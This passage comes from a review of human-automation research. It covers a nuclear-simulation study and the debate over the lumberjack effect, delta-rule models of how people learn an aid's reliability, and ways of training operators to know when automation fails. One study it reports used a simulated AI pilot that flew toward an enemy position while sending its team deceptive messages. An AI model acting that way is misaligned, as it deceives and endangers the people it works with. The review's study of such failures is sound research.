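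Every scenario involved a relief valve that stuck open, according to Skraaning and Jamieson's later reply to critics. The crew first spent about 30 minutes testing the pressure relief system. One of the 16 pilot valves failed and left its relief valve open, and the crew was supposed to compensate by closing a separate block valve. Then a disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, triggered the relief system again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically and the same problem returned.

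The degree of automation had no statistically significant effect on how fast or how well the crews responded. Their situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, which is the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. This trend accounted for 30% of the variation in situation awareness (p = 0.01). However, the operators reported that cooperation with the automation got worse and that they felt more out of the loop.

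Wickens and colleagues objected that the failure was in a valve, not in the automation. Endsley defended the study on this point, because many real automation problems begin in the automation's inputs or in the equipment it controls. But she thought the study had too few crews to support its conclusion. With eight measurements at each degree of automation, it could easily have missed a real effect.

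Skraaning and Jamieson answered with a larger analysis they had already published, which added two scenarios from the same series of experiments. The effects were still not significant (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance). They estimated a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed (statistical power of 0.94). This is a good answer to the criticism that the study was too small to find anything, but it does not rule out a smaller effect.

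Endsley also pointed to three earlier studies that Jamieson and Skraaning had cited as evidence against the lumberjack effect. One had six participants, another had three for each degree of automation, and the third had 20 experienced air traffic controllers. None found a significant effect on performance when the automation was unreliable, but all three results were in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts (p = 0.16, 0.07 and 0.14). If there were no effect and each result were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in that direction one time in eight, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Skraaning and Jamieson refuse to treat such trends as findings.

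She also classified 58% of a list of 26 real automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents as involving operators who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. The problem therefore occurs in real operations as well as in laboratory studies of students. But the list is not evidence that a higher degree of automation makes the problem more likely, because it leaves out uneventful flights and does not compare aircraft with different degrees of automation.

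Endsley disputed how Skraaning and Jamieson had measured situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Endsley argued that a crew might have understood the situation only by the end, long after it needed to. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the valve problem had come up throughout the scenario and that experienced operators update their understanding as they work. They had also chosen not to pause the simulation for questions because interruptions can disturb the work. Still, a rating at the end cannot show what a crew knew when the valve stuck, so the result is weak evidence about awareness at that moment.

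One of Endsley's objections was mistaken. She doubted that awareness differed between the four degrees of automation because their confidence intervals overlapped. But every crew worked at all four degrees, so the relevant comparison is within each crew. If one crew scores 50 at one degree and 55 at another, and a second crew scores 70 and 75, both improve by 5 points even though the ranges of scores at the two degrees overlap.

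### Can an experiment show that there is no effect?

Loft thought that better statistics could settle part of the argument. A p-value of 0.78 means that differences at least as large as those observed would be common if the degree of automation made no difference. It does not say how strongly the data favour "no difference" over "some difference". Loft recommended Bayes factors, which do:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

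A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. On the scale Loft cites, more than 3 is weak evidence, more than 5 is moderate and more than 10 is strong. He suggested calculating Bayes factors for both existing and future field studies.

Skraaning and Jamieson saw the appeal but worried about replacing one flawed method with another, because the answer depends on what the researcher believes beforehand. Their worry is reasonable, since calculating the denominator requires the researcher to specify how large the effect would be if it existed. A researcher who expects enormous effects will find that modest data favour "no effect", while one who expects tiny effects may find that the same data barely distinguish an effect from no effect. Researchers could reduce the problem by taking the expected size from the laboratory experiments and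 reporting how the result changes with other sizes.

However, the stuck valve may be a mismatch between the experiment and the question, which no statistical method can fix. Endsley argued that another stuck valve would hardly have surprised the crews after the first scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that performance still varied widely. Some crews never found the block valve solution, and others found it late or had to work it out again in a later scenario. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but the crews may still have expected the failure.

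The researchers' own description strengthens Endsley's point. They designed the first phase of each scenario to let the crew observe the valve failure before it became dangerous, so by the time of the disturbance the crew had already seen which valve would not close. By contrast, participants in the typical laboratory study have no warning before the automation fails.

The nuclear study may therefore be weaker evidence of a difference between professionals and students than either side supposed. If the lumberjack effect comes partly from being unprepared, it should shrink for anyone who can see the cause of the trouble in advance. This explanation is an inference, and the operators' experience, the realistic setting or the small number of crews could also account for the result. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same scenarios with and without the preliminary valve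 test, using both professionals and novices.

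## Can operators learn the pattern from experience?

Researchers know most about how people learn an aid's overall failure rate, because aids in laboratory studies usually fail at random. People learn this rate slowly and inconsistently, even with feedback after every decision. Learning which conditions make an aid fail is harder, because operators have to work out which conditions matter and keep track of the aid's record under each one.

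### Learning how often automation fails

The most detailed data come from the vessel-classification experiments that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed, which Jack Hutchinson and colleagues ran with 260 students at the University of Western Australia. After every vessel, the students moved a slider to show the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The slider reset to 50% each time, so they had to give a fresh answer. Most earlier studies had asked people about an aid's reliability only after a block of many decisions. Strickland and colleagues excluded 20 students who did not seem to be engaging with the question, for example because they left the slider at 50% more than half the time.

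| Experiment | Vessels | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 vessels, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | 75% throughout, or alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels |
| 3 | 160 | 90%, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 vessels, then 90% again |

Nobody warned the students about the changes. On average, their estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it and never quite reached it. The latest recommendation also had a large effect on their estimates, which were higher after a correct one than after a wrong one.

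In these experiments, that reaction was a mistake. Each batch of eight or ten vessels had a fixed number of errors, so the next recommendation was slightly more likely to be right after an error. In a batch of ten with three errors, for example, the second recommendation is wrong 22% of the time after an error and 33% of the time after a correct answer. Outside the laboratory, reacting to recent results is often sensible. If an attacker tampers with an aid, its record from last month is a poor guide to what it will do today.

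The students' estimates were therefore sensitive to the aid's reliability but not well calibrated. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines sensitivity and calibration separately, varying how much experience people have with a system and how noticeable its errors are. The distinction is also useful for the fog aid, because an operator who knows that the aid is worse in fog, but not how much worse, can still be more careful at the right times.

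### The delta rule

Strickland and colleagues fitted seven models of learning to each student's answers, plus a baseline in which the estimate never changes. One of the more successful was the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. If the estimate is 0.80 and the learning rate is 0.1, a correct recommendation raises the estimate to 0.82 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.72. Each update also reduces the weight of older outcomes, so recent ones count most.

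A statistician who assumed that the aid's reliability never changed would instead give every outcome equal weight. After 900 correct recommendations and 100 wrong ones, 20 more errors in a row would lower the statistician's estimate only from 90% to about 88%. The delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03 would lower it to 49%. Strickland and colleagues included an equal-weight model, and it described very few of the students well.

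A single learning rate could not reproduce everything the students did. A rate high enough to match their reaction to the latest outcome made the model follow longer changes in reliability badly. The best-fitting model runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. It uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which is a sign that the aid's reliability may have changed.

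For the students whose aid began at 95%, the average parameters were a starting estimate of 0.74, a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.30. The table applies them to a made-up run of five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Model's prediction of the student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 | 74% |
| Right | 0.748 | 0.831 | 0.083 | 75% |
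| Right | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.135 | 76% |
| Wrong | 0.733 | 0.579 | 0.154 | 73% |
| Wrong | 0.711 | 0.376 | 0.335 | 38% |
| Right | 0.719 | 0.594 | 0.125 | 72% |

At the first error, the slow estimate falls to 0.755 + 0.03 × (0 − 0.755) = 0.733, and the fast one falls from 0.890 to 0.579. The gap stays below the threshold, so the predicted answer hardly changes. The second error widens the gap past the 0.30 threshold, and the answer drops to 38%. A single correct recommendation then brings it back to 72%. These are group averages, so individual students may not have followed this pattern, and the model also includes random variation in the answers.

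The slow rate helps to explain the lag, because it takes about 23 vessels to close half the gap between the estimate and a new level of reliability. In the second experiment the reliability changed every 40 vessels, when about 30% of the gap would still have remained. The fast rate closes half the gap in less than two vessels, but it also makes the estimate swing with every chance error.

Strickland and colleagues compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-rate model scored best in seven of the eight conditions, and also in the eighth when they left out one student with idiosyncratic answers.

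### Differences between people

Students learned in different ways, and 83% of them had a clear best-fitting model. Among these students, one of the two delta-rule models fit best for 26% to 61%, depending on the experimental condition. Up to 37% best fit a model in which people keep their estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold and then change it in one jump. These students reacted little to the latest outcome but still learned something over the longer run.

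The baseline model, which assumes no learning, also fit some students best. The share of such students reached 47% when the aid's reliability dropped only from 90% to 70%. Some of them may not have been trying, but the drop was also easy to miss, because it added only eight errors over 40 vessels before the aid recovered.

Two operators who have watched the same aid make the same errors may therefore hold quite different views of it. Even if they hold the same view, they may act on it differently. Strickland and colleagues modelled only students' beliefs about the aid, and Hutchinson and colleagues had found that students' acceptance of its advice resembled their reliability estimates only in some ways.

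### Why one running estimate is not enough

All of these learners would have trouble with the fog aid, which is right 97.5% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. Suppose an operator follows a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03 and has an estimate of 97.5% after a long clear spell. Fog then comes in and stays for 40 vessels. On average, the estimate falls to 88% after ten foggy vessels and 71% after all 40. When the fog lifts, the estimate is far too low for clear weather. After enough clear days it returns to 97.5%, which is again far too high when the next fog comes in.

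A higher learning rate shortens these periods of error but doesn't remove them, since the estimate still responds only to results. If foggy and clear cases alternate quickly, the estimate stays near 90%, which is wrong in both kinds of weather.

An operator can avoid this by keeping a separate estimate for each condition and updating only the one that applies:

new r(c) = old r(c) + α × (outcome − old r(c)), where c is the current condition

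Here r(c) is the operator's estimate of the aid's conditional reliability R(c). The first spell of fog is as bad as before, because the operator has no experience of fog on which to base the estimate. But the estimate for fog then stays at 71% through the clear weather, so the operator begins the second spell there instead of at 97.5%.

To learn this way, the operator must remember the weather along with each result and suspect that weather matters. An operator who does can learn from a few cases. Suppose the operator is deciding whether the aid's reliability in fog is 60% or the usual 97.5%. An error in fog is 16 times as likely if reliability is 60% (0.40 / 0.025), and a correct answer is about 0.62 times as likely (0.60 / 0.975). If the aid makes two errors on five vessels in fog, those results are about 60 times as likely at 60% reliability as at 97.5%.

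Without that suspicion, an operator has too many possibilities to track. Tracking every combination of fog or clear weather, day or night, and six vessel types takes 24 separate records. The 160 vessels in Hutchinson's longer experiments would provide an average of fewer than seven cases for each.

Hutchinson's experiments could not show whether people learn how an aid's accuracy varies with conditions, because the aid's errors were unrelated to the vessels' features. One of the models that Strickland and colleagues tested uses a kind of context, predicting the next result from what followed the same sequence of right and wrong answers earlier in the session. This model fit almost none of the participants, but that is no evidence against people learning how fog affects the aid's accuracy, because an operator can see fog without remembering a sequence of past answers.

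### Experiments with a pattern to find

Few experiments have given people a real pattern to discover, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes research comparing patterns of AI errors as scarce. In an early study, *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) examined automation whose reliability depends on context. They measured how well people detected its failures and where they looked. Eye movements are a useful check on the detection results, because an operator who has learned the pattern should look at the automation more often when it is likely to fail, even if they still miss some failures.

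In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) identified two properties of an AI's error boundary that affect how well people learn it. Parsimony is the simplicity of the rule that separates the AI's errors from its correct answers. "Wrong in fog" is more parsimonious than "wrong about tankers in fog and about fishing boats at night". Stochasticity is how inconsistently the AI errs when the rule applies. The fog aid's boundary is stochastic because the aid is wrong about two foggy vessels in five. If it misidentified every vessel in fog, the boundary would be deterministic. They also varied the task's dimensionality, the number of features that describe each case. With more features, a person has more places to look for a rule.

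All three affected both people's mental models of the AI and the team's performance. People understood the AI better when its error boundary was simple and consistent. This is to be expected. If an aid is wrong about every foggy vessel, the pattern is obvious after three of them. But the fog aid is right in 60% of foggy cases, so about 22% of operators would see three correct answers in their first three foggy cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and might conclude that fog is harmless.

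Improving an aid can therefore make its error pattern harder to learn. Suppose engineers improve the fog aid until it is wrong about only 10% of vessels in fog. An error is then only four times as likely in fog as in clear weather, down from 16 times. The improvement is still worth having, since it removes three-quarters of the errors in fog. But if engineers are choosing between two models of similar accuracy, the results are a reason to prefer the one whose errors follow the simpler rule.

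People seem to pick up very simple patterns. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 participants an aid that warned of drone collisions. A miss-prone version failed to warn of some real dangers, and a false-alarm-prone version warned of dangers that did not exist. Participants acted on warnings more often with the miss-prone aid, and refrained from acting during silence more often with the false-alarm-prone aid. Jackson and colleagues call the first behaviour "compliance" and reserve "reliance" for the second. In effect, participants treated the aid's warnings and its silences as differing in reliability.

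This pattern is much easier to learn than one that depends on fog, because the condition is the aid's own output, which has only two values. When both kinds of error were equally noticeable, operators behaved differently with the two versions of the aid, but their trust fell by a similar amount with either, so the trust ratings would not have revealed the difference.

People may not use a condition that predicts failures, even when they can see it. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The condition to learn was which display they were looking at. If all three displayed the same number of events, the least reliable one would produce 60% of the errors and the most reliable one 10%. Yet eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about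 equally, and they were about equally good at detecting failures on all three. They may not have learned the difference in reliability, or they may have learned it and still scanned the displays evenly.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) tested a harder pattern in the video game StarCraft 2. Participants defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI agent. The researchers deliberately gave the agents weaknesses. One agent stopped attacking and only walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The agent did badly in about a third of the waves of attackers, so a player who knew the rule could take over at the right moments or lure the enemy elsewhere.

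Participants had played the game for 50 to 100 hours and had a strong incentive to understand the agent. Even so, the researchers found no evidence that playing alongside it significantly improved their understanding or their results. Both improved after participants received explanations of what the agent was doing.

The study suggests that this sort of pattern is hard to learn, but it is weaker evidence that people can't learn patterns at all. The rule combined two features, and no player would normally think to watch for one of them, an odd number of marines. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out some learning. But learned models can have equally arbitrary weaknesses, and operators might be no better at finding those.

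Many real patterns lie between these cases. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an aid for avoiding ship collisions that was set to err more often on harder problems, a pattern the paper describes as highly plausible for real-world automation. Problems were harder when the ships would pass closer together, which made it more difficult to judge which way to turn. People can partly sense difficulty for themselves, but this may not help them much, since they also do worse on the hard problems.

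### What people expect at the start

Operators begin with assumptions about what the automation will be good at. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured some of these assumptions in 203 people recruited online. Each participant answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so differences in the estimates reflected what participants expected of people and of AI.

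A third of the participants never learned the true scores. They estimated that an AI partner scored 3.0 questions higher per set than they had, compared with 0.8 for a human partner. Participants also expected an AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. In the terms used for the fog aid, they started out closer to assuming that R(c) is the same for every c. That assumption gives an operator little reason to keep separate records for each c.

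The other participants learned the true scores after each set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Most of the quick adjustment must have concerned how good the partner was in general, because after four sets participants had seen its score on each topic only once. Even after all 16 sets, participants rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

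Kelly and colleagues ran the study in January 2023, when few people had much experience of AI systems that answer questions. People who use them daily may have learned to expect more uneven performance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to an AI tool that fails at tasks a person would find easy. They expected such failures to discourage people from using the tool, because earlier studies had found that people think less of a system after it makes errors on easy tasks.

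The 577 participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them $0.50.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.21 |

Bids fell by only $0.06 as failures increased from one to five. They would have fallen by $0.20, from $0.45 to $0.25, if participants had taken the observed success rate at face value. Participants had reason to give that rate less weight, since success on the new diagrams would also depend on their own instructions to the tool.

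The average bid was $0.23 after the tool failed on simple diagrams and $0.25 after it failed on complex ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.16). In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

These results do not show whether participants learned the pattern. Someone who had noticed that the tool fails on complex diagrams should bid more for simple diagrams and less for complex ones. The main comparison averages bids over all diagrams, which would hide this difference. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which some errors follow an easily noticed pattern, some depend on obscure features, such as unusual characters in the labels, and some have no pattern. They expect a hard-to-notice pattern to reduce reliance more than a surprising one.

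### Obstacles outside the laboratory

In most of these experiments, the automation was wrong at least one time in ten, but failures in service are often much rarer. Suppose an aid is wrong about one in 1,000 vessels in fog and one in 10,000 in clear weather. Over two years, an operator who handles 100 vessels in fog and 400 in clear weather each month will see an average of 2.4 errors in fog and about one in clear weather. Nobody could tell from three or four errors that the aid is ten times worse in fog.

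Gradual changes are also hard to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses the reports of 60 participants who had to detect a loss of reliability over 100 trials without any alert. The loss was 5%, 10% or zero. A small loss can be hard to distinguish from chance. For example, an aid whose reliability has fallen from 90% to 85% makes 15 errors in 100 cases on average, but an aid that is still 90% reliable makes at least 15 about 7% of the time.

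Hutchinson's students saw the correct answer after every vessel, which few operators do. When people have to find the errors themselves, they notice some kinds more easily than others. Participants in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. People who overlook misses could come to think an aid is more cautious than it is, like the operator who never heard about the missed smugglers.

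Operators' beliefs about an aid also affect what they can learn about it later. Some of the StarCraft players decided after a few failures that the agent was terrible and were reluctant to use it again, which left them with fewer chances to see it do well. Similarly, an operator who stops consulting the vessel aid in fog won't find out that a software update has fixed it.

This makes false patterns hard to correct, and they are also easy to find. Suppose an aid's errors are random, and the operator considers ten irrelevant features, such as day or night and inbound or outbound, each of which splits the cases in half. The chance that the first four errors all fall on the same side of a given feature is one in eight. If the features are independent, the chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is about 74%. An operator who looks hard enough will therefore usually find a rule that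 fits all of the first few errors. If the operator is less accurate than the aid, acting on that rule makes the team worse, as taking over in fog did when the aid was equally reliable in all weather.

The StarCraft players also invented explanations, often by treating the agent as a person. They said it was scared of big enemies or got overwhelmed, and they read elaborate tactics into simple behaviour such as attacking the nearest enemy. Some rejected correct explanations of its failures because no human would fail that way. Druce and colleagues found these beliefs surprisingly persistent. An operator who explains a machine's errors by analogy with human ones will look for the conditions that make it fail among the things people find difficult, and may never consider the number of marines or the colour of a crane.

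High workload makes failure patterns harder to learn. In the study of the three kinds of display, people detected fewer failures when workload was high, and an operator can't learn from an unnoticed error. Hutchinson's students, by contrast, had only one task. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop tracking an aid's performance for a while and fall back on their previous opinion of it. If failures are most common in difficult conditions, when operators are also busiest, operators will learn least during the periods with the most errors.

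Experienced operators may do better than the participants in these studies, who were mostly students, online workers and video game players with at most a few hours' exposure to the automation. Hutchinson's students saw no more than 160 recommendations, which a professional might see in a week. Strickland and colleagues expect that experts who are confident in their view of an aid would revise that view only after a notable event, rather than after every outcome. This would keep chance errors from distorting a correct view of the pattern, but would also make experts slower to adapt when an update changes the pattern.

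The evidence that experts learn failure conditions comes mostly from field cases, such as rail signallers who used their experience to judge when to step in before Automatic Route Setting acted. In that case, nobody compared the signallers' predictions with the system's actual errors, so some of their rules may have been wrong. Researchers could test this directly by giving experienced operators automation with an undisclosed failure condition, letting them work with it for weeks, and then asking them to predict its errors on new cases.

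## Does it help to tell operators when the automation will fail?

Learning a failure pattern from experience takes many cases and prompt feedback, and operators often have neither. If someone already knows the pattern, it should be quicker to tell operators before they start. An instructor can state how often the automation is right, explain when and why it goes wrong, or let operators practise on chosen failures. Hearing that the vessel aid often errs in fog helps operators pick out its bad recommendations, which hearing that it is 90% reliable does not. Practice can teach operators how to handle a failure without teaching them what causes it.

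### Giving a single figure

An overall reliability figure tells operators whether it is sensible to follow the aid by default, but some people misuse it. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, describe a laboratory study by Wiegmann (2002) in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as it was supposed to be right, for instance on 80% of trials if it was supposed to be right 80% of the time. If each trial has two possible answers and participants cannot tell good advice from bad, someone who accepts 80% of such an aid's recommendations at random will be right on 80% of those and 20% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Accepting every recommendation would give 80%.

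Rejecting advice helps only if the operator does it in the right cases. Suppose an operator hears that the fog aid is 90% reliable, overrides it on 100 of every 1,000 vessels, and classifies 80 of those correctly. If the 100 are a random sample of all vessels, the team is right 89% of the time, slightly worse than the aid alone. If they are a random sample of the vessels in fog, the team is right 92% of the time. With Wiegmann's result in mind, Woroch and colleagues told their trainees when the automation would be reliable but gave them no percentages.

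### Naming the failure condition

Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman argued for this kind of training in 1998. They treated trust as a prediction of how an aid will perform in the current situation. On this view, training should teach users to recognise the situations in which they can trust the aid, rather than simply raise or lower their trust.

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested a small amount of such training on air traffic controllers. The controllers looked for aircraft conflicts with a tool that was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, where certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group learned that the tool would be less reliable in these scenarios.

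The trained controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight, as Masalonis had predicted, but overall performance did not differ between the groups. Trained controllers were more likely to report conflicts, whether or not the conflicts were real. This shift in bias may still be useful, even without an improvement in sensitivity. For example, if a controller's detection rate rises from 80% to 88% while the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 17%, d′ stays at about 2.1, but the controller misses 12 conflicts in 100 instead of 20.

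Trained controllers were also more willing in general to accept the tool's judgements without question. Masalonis considered this mostly appropriate, but it is a surprising effect of a warning. Perhaps knowing where the tool was weak made them more comfortable relying on it elsewhere.

The study by Woroch and colleagues, for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested a similar idea on 16 volunteers who had never managed traffic flow. In each four-minute scenario, they rerouted five flights around severe weather, trying to choose the highest-scoring of six open routes for each flight. The routes differed in weather, congestion and delay. In most scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three. When the tool was reliable and recommended a single route, it chose the best one for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. When it was unreliable, it never recommended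 the best route.

The tool used one of two algorithms. Algorithm X was reliable for eastbound flights and Algorithm Y for westbound flights, so participants needed to know both the algorithm and the direction to predict whether the tool would be reliable. Half the participants saw three extra slides that explained this pattern. According to the slides, each algorithm's developers had consulted the airline dispatchers and air traffic staff who handled flights in the direction where it was reliable. These participants also received a reference card. The other eight heard only that the tool's reliability would vary.

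After each scenario, participants rated the tool's performance from 1 to 10:

| Group | Unreliable scenarios | Reliable scenarios | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4.03 | 7.19 | 3.16 |
| Untrained | 4.75 | 5.46 | 0.71 |

The trained group's trust had much better resolution, in Lee and See's sense. Their reported reliance followed the same pattern, whereas the untrained group reported relying on the tool about equally in both kinds of scenario.

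The training had a less consistent effect on performance. Trained participants chose better routes on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.089). The groups did about equally well at low workload (p = 0.70), and the trained group did better at high workload (p = 0.01).

Time pressure is the likely reason. Looking up a route took three seconds, so checking every route the tool had not recommended took 45 to 75 seconds of the four minutes. That was manageable when the side tasks required eight responses but harder when they required 20. Participants who knew the tool was reliable in the current scenario could skip most of the checking.

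The benefit was modest even at high workload. All the group averages were between 4,000 and 4,300 points out of a nominal 5,000, so the trained group's advantage was less than 6% of the maximum. The study may also overstate how much the training would help at work. During practice, the researchers told untrained participants that the tool was using a blend of the two algorithms, which made the pattern harder to work out. Real operators might discover part of the pattern on their own.

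With eight people in each group, some differences may also be due to chance. For example, trained participants rated the physical demands of the task at 2.8 out of 10 and untrained participants rated them at 5.6, although both groups had the same flights and side tasks. Trained participants may have looked up fewer routes, but three training slides seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Woroch and colleagues expect experienced traffic managers to react differently from novices. These managers already have solutions that have worked for them, and may ignore a tool whose advice differs. Their training might therefore need to focus on situations where the tool does better than they do.

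### Explaining why the automation errs

An explanation can also lead people to trust automation when they shouldn't. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments in which students, helped by an automated aid, judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

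People may discount errors that they can explain. In the delta rule, this would mean a lower learning rate for errors than for correct answers. Suppose an operator's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after a correct recommendation, but only a twentieth of the way towards 0 after an error. If the aid is right 60% of the time, the operator's average estimate x settles where the two kinds of update balance:

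0.6 × 0.10 × (1 − x) = 0.4 × 0.05 × x

This gives x = 0.75. The operator would go on overestimating the aid by 15 percentage points, however long they worked with it.

Knowing why an aid makes errors also doesn't necessarily help people predict them. If an instructor explains that shadows sometimes resemble soldiers, the aid's mistakes will seem understandable, but the viewer still has to judge which shadows it might misidentify. A viewer who is told that the aid is unreliable at dusk can tell from the time of day when to expect errors.

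Showing people how an aid works could likewise help them find its weak points or simply make it look competent. Oduor, in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, showed participants an aid's algorithm as text or as a diagram. Seeing the algorithm in either format affected the trust they reported, which suggests that the content mattered more than the presentation.

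The FAA training told participants both when the tool was unreliable and why, so the results don't show which helped. Like the explanations in the soldier experiments, the training made people think better of the automation. At the end, trained participants rated the tool's recommendations 7.1 out of 10, while untrained participants rated them 5.0. But the trained participants had also learned where the tool was unreliable, and said they relied on it less there.

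### Practising on failures

Instructors can also let operators experience failures in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice. This training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

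Experience of poor automation does not always have this effect. In another process-control simulation, 40 people trained for three hours with automation that was right either all of the time or half of the time. Their training had little influence on their performance or complacency in a later two-and-a-half-hour test. People who train with a system that is wrong half the time may learn only that the system is bad, and that lesson is no longer useful when they move to a better one.

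General warnings are easier to prepare than realistic failures, but they may improve performance less. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, trained 30 teams on a drone simulation like the one Cooke described. In each team, two participants worked as navigator and photographer, and a researcher pretended to be an AI pilot. Ten teams received standard training. The researchers told another ten that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, so they would need to be persistent with it. In those teams' practice mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted them to resend the message.

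The last ten teams received communication training. During their practice mission, the pilot sent information earlier and asked for missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60, to encourage participants to share information promptly too.

All the teams then flew five missions. In later missions the pilot sometimes misunderstood messages, and in one it flew towards an enemy position while sending deceptive messages. The warned teams were no better than the standard group at overcoming these failures. The teams trained in communication did better (p = 0.024), even though their training did not cover the pilot's failures. They also photographed targets more efficiently than the standard group.

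After the last mission, the warned teams agreed more strongly than the others that they trusted the pilot, but a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence found no significant difference. Johnson and colleagues interpret the higher trust as a sign of better calibrated expectations. That is plausible, but the warned teams trusted the pilot more without performing better, so they may instead have become more forgiving.

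The warned teams had practised with a slow pilot and then met one that misunderstood or deceived them. Resending a message can overcome a delay, and persistence also helped with misunderstandings. Persistence with the pilot was not enough in the hijacking, where the team had to notice that the aircraft was heading the wrong way and report it to someone else.

### Finding the failure conditions of a learned model

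In the experiments on naming a condition, the researchers knew the failure pattern because they had built it into the automation. With a learned model, somebody first has to find the pattern in data. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues have developed methods for finding such patterns and for teaching them to users before they start work, a step they call onboarding.

Their 2023 method starts with cases for which the researchers know the correct answer, the model's answer and what people usually do with the model's help. Software converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases have similar lists. An algorithm then searches for neighbourhoods of similar cases in which people would do better to change their habits. With simple right-or-wrong scoring, the quantity to maximise is

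gain of a region = right answers with the new habit − right answers with the old habit

In the earlier fog example, the region of 200 foggy cases has a gain of 160 − 120 = 40. If the gain were zero, teaching the operator about fog would be a waste of time, even though the aid does badly in fog.

Users can't interpret a neighbourhood of embeddings, so the next step is to describe it in words. A language model receives descriptions of cases inside and outside the region and writes a rule meant to fit only those inside. The software then looks for cases the rule misclassifies and gives them to the model as counterexamples so it can revise the rule. During onboarding, users work through cases from each region, see the correct answers, and read that region's rule.

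An earlier method, from Mozannar and colleagues in 2022, used examples. They assumed that people who learn a lesson from one case will apply it to similar cases. The algorithm therefore chooses the example whose lesson would correct the most mistakes, then the one that would correct the most of the remaining mistakes, and so on. They tested this with online workers who answered questions about written passages. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples did better afterwards, but they may also have been the more careful workers.

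In tests of the 2023 method, onboarding raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points when they looked for traffic lights in degraded street images, but it did not clearly help them answer multiple-choice questions with a language model. The model's answers came with explanations, so people may already have had some basis for judging them.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested "behaviour descriptions", short statements of how a model performs on a particular group of cases. The 225 participants either identified fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people notice the model's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was accurate. The second benefit matters in the fog example because most of the operator's cases are in clear weather, where the aid is most accurate.

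These methods need a check against false patterns. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of case, and an algorithm sorts 4,000 cases into 200 groups of 20. About two of the groups will contain at least six errors by chance, an apparent failure rate of 30% or more. If researchers don't check whether the pattern holds on new cases, they may teach users to reject good advice. Users would probably hold on to a false rule from an instructor longer than one they made up themselves.

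### Trust changes more easily than performance

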